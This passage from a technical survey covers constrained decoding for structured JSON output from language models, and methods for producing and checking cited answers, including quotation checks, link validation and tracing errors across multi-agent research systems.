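| Free answer | 66.2% | 41.9% | 1.0% |
| JSON enforced from the start | 48.9% | 28.0% | 15.7% |
| Free answer, then a larger model extracts the result | 74.7% | 70.1% | 27.0% |
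| In-Writing | 77.9% | 70.3% | 39.2% |

Nguyen and colleagues explain that In-Writing beat even the free answers because of how the answers were extracted, since the reasoning was the same in both cases. For the free answers, a program looked for a phrase such as "answer is", which models often left out, so the 1.0% for swapped objects mostly reflects failures to find the answer. Such failures can distort any comparison between free and structured text, including those that seem to show that structure helps.

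Reddy and colleagues' method, Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding, calls the model twice. The model first writes an unconstrained draft, then writes the JSON under the grammar with the draft in its prompt. The draft makes the required tokens more probable, so the mask changes the model's distribution less. For Llama 3.2 1B, the average feasible mass rose from 0.46 to 0.82.

Drafting first scored higher than enforced JSON for all six models in the earlier table, and it raised Llama 3.2 1B's score on school mathematics from 15.2% to 39.0%. Four of the models took 13% to 46% longer to complete MATH-500 when they drafted first. Some of the gain may come from writing more. When both methods had the same low limit on total tokens, drafting's lead with Qwen2.5 1.5B shrank from 23 points to 3, although the limit may also have cut drafts short.

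The second call also lost correct answers. Across four models, a correct draft led to a correct final answer in 73% to 84% of cases, even though the model only had to restate it in JSON. The mask may still distort the answer, or the scoring may have rejected correct answers written in another way. The second call rarely fixed a wrong draft, giving a correct answer at most 3.3% of the time.

### Field names as instructions

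A field name comes before its value, so the model reads it before writing the value. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, tested whether its wording affects accuracy. One schema called the reasoning field `steps`. The other called it `Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps`. Le put the longer name in the schema that the decoder enforces, in the copy of the schema in the prompt, or in both. These are the results on school mathematics:

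| Model | `steps` in both | Long name enforced only | Long name in prompt only | Long name in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.1% | 79.4% | 77.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.3% | 89.1% | 84.2% | 88.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 63.4% | 69.8% | 77.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 87.6% | 89.8% | 88.9% | 91.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4% | 15.4% | 13.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5% | 48.5% | 63.5% | 68.5% |
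| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 76.4% | 82.2% | 82.8% |

The structure is the same in all four columns, so only the wording can explain the differences. Enforcing the longer name helped five models and hurt the two Llama models, possibly because the prompt specified a field called `steps` while the decoder forced the longer name. Both Llama models improved when the names in the prompt and decoder matched.

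Most developers use one schema for both purposes, so the last column is the most relevant to them. In that column, the longer name helped six of the seven models. On MATH-500, most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance, but enforcing the longer name alone cut the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 41.8% to 24.0%. Le tested only one instruction and only mathematics, so the results justify trying several names but do not support a general rule.

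The order of the fields also matters, because reasoning that comes after the answer cannot improve it. Anthropic's service writes required fields first and optional ones last. A developer who makes `answer` required and `explanation` optional will get the answer first, whatever order the schema lists them in. Anthropic also warns that the model may refuse to fill a field that asks for its step-by-step reasoning, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

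### Training a model to work under a grammar

The remedies so far do not change the model's weights. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model to choose better when a grammar limits its options. In the paper's example, a model would describe an event as "great" or "huge", but the grammar forbids both words. The model may then choose "real", and the most probable legal continuation gives "real disaster" when the right label was "major success".

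For each input, the model writes three random outputs under the grammar, and a beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at each step, adds a fourth. All four are valid, so a reward for validity, like the one in Lu and colleagues' schema training, would not distinguish them. GrammarRL combines two other rewards:

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{R_{\text{direct}}}{\sigma_{\text{direct}}} + \lambda\,\frac{R_{\text{reverse}}}{\sigma_{\text{reverse}}}$$

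The direct reward is the average log-probability per token that a frozen copy of the model gives to the output. The reverse reward measures how well that copy can predict the input from the output, which penalises vague outputs that would fit any input. The two $\sigma$ terms put the rewards on the same scale, and $\lambda$ is normally 0.5. Training then compares each output's reward with the average reward of the other three, without needing anyone to supply correct answers.

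The table shows the scores for Llama 3.1 8B, out of 100. The tasks are translating English into written labels for signs, classifying scientific abstracts, and finding names in news text.

| Method | Sign labels | Abstracts | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, most probable token | 61.1 | 47.8 | 75.2 |
| Masking with beam search | 63.2 | 51.2 | 85.7 |
| GrammarRL, most probable token | 75.4 | 56.0 | 78.7 |

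GrammarRL beat ordinary masking by an average of 9.8 points across three model sizes, without slowing inference. But beam search, which needs no training, did better at finding names. Both rewards were necessary. With only the reverse reward, the 8B model's score on names fell to 59.7, well below its score before training.

The rewards come from the model's own probabilities, so they can't correct a mistake to which the frozen copy also assigns a high probability. Tuccio and colleagues trained each version only once. A new grammar requires new training, so the method is better suited to a system that uses one schema for a long time than to a service that receives a different schema with every request.

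### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers only complete outputs, and only the rules that the decoder enforces. In Lee and colleagues' tests, enforcing a grammar raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, not to 100%. Anthropic lists several cases in which its own service can return something that does not match the schema, or cannot enforce a rule at all:

- The model may refuse a request for safety reasons. The refusal takes precedence over the schema, and the service still returns the code for a successful request.
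- The output may reach the token limit and stop before the object is complete.
- The capital letters in a fixed list of values may change. If the schema allows "Eiffel tower", the service could return "Eiffel Tower" without an error.
- The service does not support minimum or maximum values for numbers, limits on the length of a string, or most limits on the length of a list. It rejects schemas that contain them.

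A program can detect the first two cases from each response's stop reason. The third gives no signal, so the program should ignore capitals when it compares values. The fourth affects even this section's small schema, where a source number "from 1 to 3" has to become a list of the allowed values 1, 2 and 3. A rule that the height must be between 300 and 400 metres would need a check after generation. The service also rejects requests that combine JSON output with its citation feature.

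Complicated schemas are also a problem because their grammars can become very large. Anthropic limits the strict schemas in a request to a combined total of 24 optional fields and 16 fields with more than one possible type, such as "whole number or null". Compilation must finish within 180 seconds, and some schemas that meet the numerical limits are still too complex.

These limits make it harder to leave a field empty. A request can have at most 40 fields that are optional or may be null, far fewer than the 369 in the financial schema that Ferguson and colleagues tested. Anthropic suggests making optional fields required where possible. But if a required number cannot be null, the model must supply one even when the source has none, just as the contract schema forced it to choose between "yes" and "no".

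## Producing cited answers in a fixed structure and checking them

Anthropic's service can cite passages from a document or produce JSON that matches a schema, but it returns an error if a request asks for both. The citation feature splits an answer into blocks of text and attaches a list of citations to each block. Anthropic explains that citations have to come between pieces of text, which a strict schema doesn't allow.

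Asking for JSON in the prompt does not get around this. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, a page of developer documentation, a prompt that demands only JSON causes no error, but the response may contain few or no citations. The recommended workaround is to have the model write one line per field and cite the document for each line. For the Eiffel Tower question, the text of the response would be:

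```
year_finished: 1889
height_m: 330
```

A program then builds the structured data:

1. Join the text of the blocks in order and split it into lines.
2. Attach each block's citations to every line that contains part of the block.
3. Split each line at its first colon into a field name and a value. Skip lines that have no colon or an unknown field name, such as a closing remark.
4. Check that every field has a value and at least one citation.

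The last step is necessary because Anthropic guarantees neither. The developer also has to turn "330" into a number and validate the finished JSON, since no grammar constrained the text. A program is safer for this than a second call to the model, because the second call lost some correct answers in Reddy and colleagues' experiments.

### Citations stored outside the JSON

OpenAI's web search returns citations in a separate list. Each entry has a URL, a title, and the start and end positions of the text it supports. Parallel, a web research service, uses such positions to cite text within JSON. For example, a citation can cover the value "Reykjavik" in a field for a country's capital.

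Developers have had trouble getting the same result from OpenAI. In *Web search tool annotations for structured outputs*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer reports that searches succeeded but the citation list was empty whenever a schema was used. *Structured Output Breaks Annotation* describes the same fault with GPT-4.1. In *Web search on Responses API breaks inline citations*, developers report stray citation markers and JSON that breaks off early, which one of them still saw on 28 December 2025.

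Google offers search combined with an output schema as a preview feature of Gemini 3, according to a reply in *Structured output for stateGraph*, a thread on the forum of the software company LangChain. *Grounding metadata … empty when using structured output* describes a developer who tried this with Gemini 3 Flash and received the search queries, but found the fields that link text to sources empty.

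These are individual reports about older models, and both companies may have fixed the faults since. Anyone who combines the two features should test whether the output includes citations. As a fallback, OpenAI's service can list every URL the model consulted. If the schema has a field for the source's URL, a program can reject any URL that is not on this list.

### Citation by pointer

In citation by pointer, the model names the location of a passage and software copies the text there. Anthropic's citation feature first divides a document into sentences. The model writes a short reference to one or more of them, and the service converts the reference into the quoted text and its position. To cite the tower's height, the model would point to the sentence in passage 2, and the software would copy "In March 2022 a new antenna raised the Eiffel Tower from 324 to 330 metres."

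Having software copy quotes from a stored document prevents misquotation, which is why Anthropic could guarantee in an earlier version of its documentation that citations contain valid pointers to the documents. When a model wrote out its own quotes under the FRONT method, 6% to 14% of them did not come from the document it named.

The guarantee covers only the location of the copied text. If the model cites passage 1 as evidence for the height, the software will copy a sentence about 1889. The copied text helps a reader notice the error, but the procedure does not compare it with the claim.

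OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, recommends the same division of work. The model should write a stable identifier for the source, and software should turn it into a link or a highlighted passage. The developer has to choose how large a citable unit is:

- **A whole document** is the easiest to cite, but a reader may have to search an entire employee handbook for one rule.
- **A block**, such as a paragraph or a retrieved passage, is the recommended default.
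- **A range of lines** is the most precise, but it is harder for the model to get right.

The guide also suggests telling the model never to invent identifiers. A schema can enforce this rule. Citeformer, an open-source library, has the model return segments of text with source numbers and allows only the numbers 1 to N, where N is the number of sources. It then joins the segments into prose with citation markers.

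### A record for each claim

When the output has to be JSON and the built-in citations are unavailable, the schema can hold the evidence itself. One design gives every claim a record with a source number, an exact quotation and the claim. For the Eiffel Tower question, a good response would be:

```json
{
  "records": [
    {
      "source": 1,
      "quote": "Workers finished the Eiffel Tower in March 1889",
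      "claim": "Workers finished the Eiffel Tower in 1889."
    },
    {
      "source": 2,
      "quote": "a new antenna raised the Eiffel Tower from 324 to 330 metres",
      "claim": "The Eiffel Tower is now 330 metres tall."
    }
  ],
  "answer": "Workers finished the Eiffel Tower in 1889. The Eiffel Tower is now 330 metres tall."
}
```

The schema allows four values for `source`: 1, 2, 3 and `not_found`. If no passage supports a claim, the model outputs `not_found` and leaves the quotation empty. The program can then delete the claim or mark it as unsourced. If other software needs the height as a number, the record can include a `value` field, and the program should check that this number matches the claim.

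The quotation comes before the claim so that the model can base the claim on the text it has just quoted. If the claim came first, the model would have to find a quotation for a claim it had already written, which makes post-rationalization more likely. All the fields should be required so that Anthropic's service keeps them in this order.

Listing `not_found` among the allowed values also avoids a field with two alternative structures, which would count towards Anthropic's limit on such fields. However, defining one kind of record with a source and another without would prevent contradictory records, such as one with a quotation but no source. This can be done with `anyOf`, which Google demonstrates for sorting spam from other messages.

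### Four checks

The response above passes four checks. The table shows what each check would catch if the response were different, and what it would miss.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| The identifier exists | The height cites passage 4 | The height cites passage 1, which gives no height |
| The quotation occurs in the source | The quotation for passage 2 reads "is now 330 metres tall" | "The Paris World's Fair of 1889", copied exactly from passage 3, is the evidence for the completion date |
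| The quotation supports the claim | The sentence about 1889 is the evidence for the height | The model wrote 330 from memory and then found a suitable quotation |
| No claim lacks a record | The answer adds that Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower, without a record | The answer leaves out the height altogether |

To check the identifier, a program compares the source number with the list of passages. This check should never fail if the schema already limits the numbers, but it takes almost no compute and catches errors when someone has forgotten to update the schema.

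**Quotation.** The program searches the cited passage for the quoted words. It should ignore differences in spacing, line breaks and the style of quotation marks, because these often change when software extracts text from a PDF. It should not accept near matches, because a misquotation such as "from 324 to 340 metres" differs from the true wording by only one character.

**Support.** An entailment model or another judge checks whether the quotation implies the claim, with the error rates described in the section on scoring. The judge should also read the surrounding text, because a quotation such as "the tower is 300 metres tall" could come from the sentence "Some guidebooks wrongly state that the tower is 300 metres tall". Even a perfect judge cannot tell whether the source is out of date or whether the model relied on it. Testing whether the model relied on the source requires a separate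 experiment, such as the planting test.

**Completeness.** The program splits the answer into sentences and looks for a record that makes the same claim as each one. A sentence with two facts can pass the check if the record's quotation supports only one and the judge misses the error, so it helps to require one fact per record. A system can avoid most of this check by building the answer from the records, as Citeformer does with its segments. It still needs a list of what the user asked for to detect that a requested fact, such as a height, is missing.

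### When the source field cannot be empty

The `not_found` option matters most when the search step fails. Suppose the search returns passages 1 and 3 but not passage 2, and the model learned the height in training. It might assign a probability of 0.90 to `not_found`, 0.07 to passage 1 and 0.03 to passage 3. If the schema allows only the two passages, masking `not_found` raises the probability of passage 1 to 0.07/0.10, or 70%.

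The model must then also fill in the quotation. If it copies the sentence about 1889, the record passes the identifier and quotation checks, and only the support check can reject it. Even a judge that rejects 92% of unsupported claims, as FACT's did, would let about 8 of every 100 forced citations reach the user marked as verified.

A model can also choose `not_found` when a passage contains the answer. Tests should therefore include questions with and without a supporting passage, and count both kinds of mistake.

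### Citing while writing or afterwards

A model can write citations along with its answer, as in the record above, or a separate step can add them to a finished draft. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B for all but one method. ALCE contains questions, and LongBench-Cite contains questions about long documents. The task in REASONS is to name the papers that a scientific sentence should cite, and the task in FEVER is to provide evidence for short factual claims.

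The study compared citations with a list of reference sources. "Correctness" in the table is the F1 score against that list, so it doesn't measure whether the cited sources support the claims. "Coverage" is the share of sources on the list that appear in the response. The advanced methods add a reasoning step when the model cites while writing, and repeated searching and verification when it cites afterwards.

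| Dataset | Method | Correctness, while writing | Correctness, afterwards | Coverage, while writing | Coverage, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | Retrieval | 31.9% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| ALCE | Advanced | 20.5% | 42.2% | 37.2% | 74.8% |
| LongBench-Cite | Retrieval | 16.7% | 9.3% | 57.7% | 78.0% |
| LongBench-Cite | Advanced | 12.1% | 11.5% | 65.2% | 78.2% |
| REASONS | Retrieval | 28.2% | 27.2% | 80.2% | 81.4% |
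| REASONS | Advanced | 27.2% | 25.9% | 97.0% | 98.9% |
| FEVER | Retrieval | 76.9% | 67.1% | 70.2% | 75.4% |
| FEVER | Advanced | 93.7% | 76.6% | 27.2% | 74.4% |

Citing after writing had higher coverage in every row, but higher correctness only on ALCE. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing after writing as the default for high-stakes uses, and citing while writing where precision matters most, such as strict claim verification.

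Two human annotators also found every claim properly supported more often when citations were added afterwards (78% of responses) than in the other responses (69%). These averages combine several methods, some tested on only one or two of the datasets, so they do not isolate the effect of when the citations were added.

The automatic scores also have problems. The paper defines coverage and citation recall in almost the same words, yet retrieval with citations added afterwards scored 62.0% for coverage and 27.7% for recall on ALCE. On the same dataset, adding citations without retrieval scored 88.1% for correctness, far above every method that used retrieval. This result contradicts the paper's conclusion that retrieval does most to improve citations, and may be an artefact of how the researchers adapted the dataset.

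Gao and colleagues had earlier found the opposite. Citation recall fell sharply when they matched passages to answers that ChatGPT had written without being given sources. Adding citations after an answer is drafted can work only if the draft contains claims that the available sources support.

A later step can also remove or repair bad citations. Chaganti (2026) tried this in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* with a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote short reports on 63 research topics. An entailment model judged that the sources supported 44% of the cited claims in the first drafts. Deleting unsupported claims, rewriting them or attaching other sources raised this to 66–69%. But the reports then cited 27–30% of the expected papers, down from 39%, because the repairs also removed citations to relevant papers.

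Showing the model more of each source before it wrote avoided this drawback. In longer reports, lengthening the extract from 400 to 1,500 characters raised the supported share from 45% to 58%, while the share of expected papers cited stayed at about 40%. A second judge found a similar gain. The longer extracts also included text beyond the abstract, so the gain may come from which part of the paper the model saw as well as how much.

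For the record design, it makes sense to give the model generous extracts in the prompt, have it cite them as it writes, and search again only for claims marked `not_found`. The system should label any citation found in that second search, because the model cannot have used the source when it wrote the claim.

### Correcting invented references

Citations to web pages can be checked by testing their links instead of identifiers. Rao and colleagues built a small tool, urlhealth, that requests a URL and classifies it as live, dead but archived, probably invented, or unknown. They gave it to three models with web search, which could use it to test their own links and replace bad ones over several rounds. The table shows the results on 435 expert questions. The last two columns compare the number of URLs per question in this test and in the larger test, where the models did not have the tool.

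| Model | Dead links before | Dead links after | Unknown after | URLs per question with the tool | URLs per question in the larger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% | 11.1 | 46.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% | 9.7 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% | 18.4 | 28.3 |

The improvement is large, but the remaining rates are underestimates because they leave out the unknown links. When the researchers opened 600 such links in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share holds for each model, about 3% of the links from GPT-5.1 and Claude were still dead, and about 1% of those from Gemini.

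GPT-5.1 also cited about a quarter as many URLs as in the larger test. Some of its improvement may therefore come from citing fewer URLs, though the two tests differed in other ways.

The tool helps only if the model acts on its results. In a preliminary run, the smaller GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing URLs that the tool had already flagged. After as many as 14 rounds, 48 invented URLs remained, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were not live. Having a program delete rejected links is safer than relying on the model to do it. Rao and colleagues also suggest preventing the problem by allowing a model to cite only pages it has visited.

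A model could still get a perfect score by replacing a dead link with a live page that does not support the claim.

### Finding which agent introduced an error

Deep research systems often divide the work among several agents. A searcher collects and condenses pages, a researcher writes notes from them, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Any of these agents can introduce a mistake that reaches the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) locate mistakes by comparing each agent's output with its input.

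For each sentence, a judging model finds the parts of the agent's input that support it. The method then assigns one of four errors, or none:

- **Hallucination:** the input does not fully support the sentence.
- **Reliance on uncited input:** the input supports the sentence, but only with the help of text that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** cited input supports the sentence, but the agent dropped the citations.
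- **Insufficient citations:** the sentence has citations, but not all the ones it needs.

The method traces an error in the final report backwards, starting with the agent that wrote the report. If that agent's sentence matches its input, the method checks the agent that supplied the input, and continues until it finds an error or reaches an original document. Suppose the researcher misreads passage 2 and notes a height of 340 metres, and the orchestrator copies the figure with its citation. The orchestrator's sentence matches its input, so the method attributes the error to the researcher.

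Hirsch and colleagues tested three open-source systems on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. The table leaves out AI-Q's planner. A dash means the method traced no final errors to that agent.

| System | Agent | Sentences or extracts with a mistake | Share of final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.4% |
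| AI-Q | Searcher, copied extracts | 3.8% | – |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter, which writes chapters | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | 46.6% | – |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summaries | 0.9% | – |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, copied extracts | 6.4% | – |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | – |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summaries | 14.9% | – |

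Agents that condensed one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. AI-Q's searcher, which summarised all the results of a search together, made far more. About 70% of the mistakes by AI-Q's orchestrator were citation errors, and the rest were hallucinations. In TrajectoryKit, which runs every agent on a small model, 95% of the final errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that did not contain it.

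AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 71% of its sentences, but the tracing attributed only 15% of errors to it. Many of its notes may never have reached the report, but the tracing also undercounts earlier agents' errors because it works backwards and stops at the first error it finds. If the researcher wrongly writes 340 metres and the orchestrator repeats the figure without a citation, the tracing stops at the orchestrator's missing citation and never reaches the researcher's mistake.

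The labels are also uncertain. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, the method's labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time. That agreement is high enough for comparing agents but too low to rely on the label in a single case.

Hirsch and colleagues used the results to make two changes to AI-Q and tested each separately on 50 questions. Replacing the researcher's notes with copied extracts from the sources raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. Neither change noticeably affected overall report quality. The recall scores have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the recall gains could be partly due to chance. The precision gain from copied extracts is better supported, and it suggests that agents should pass each other the source number and exact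 quotation instead of a summary.
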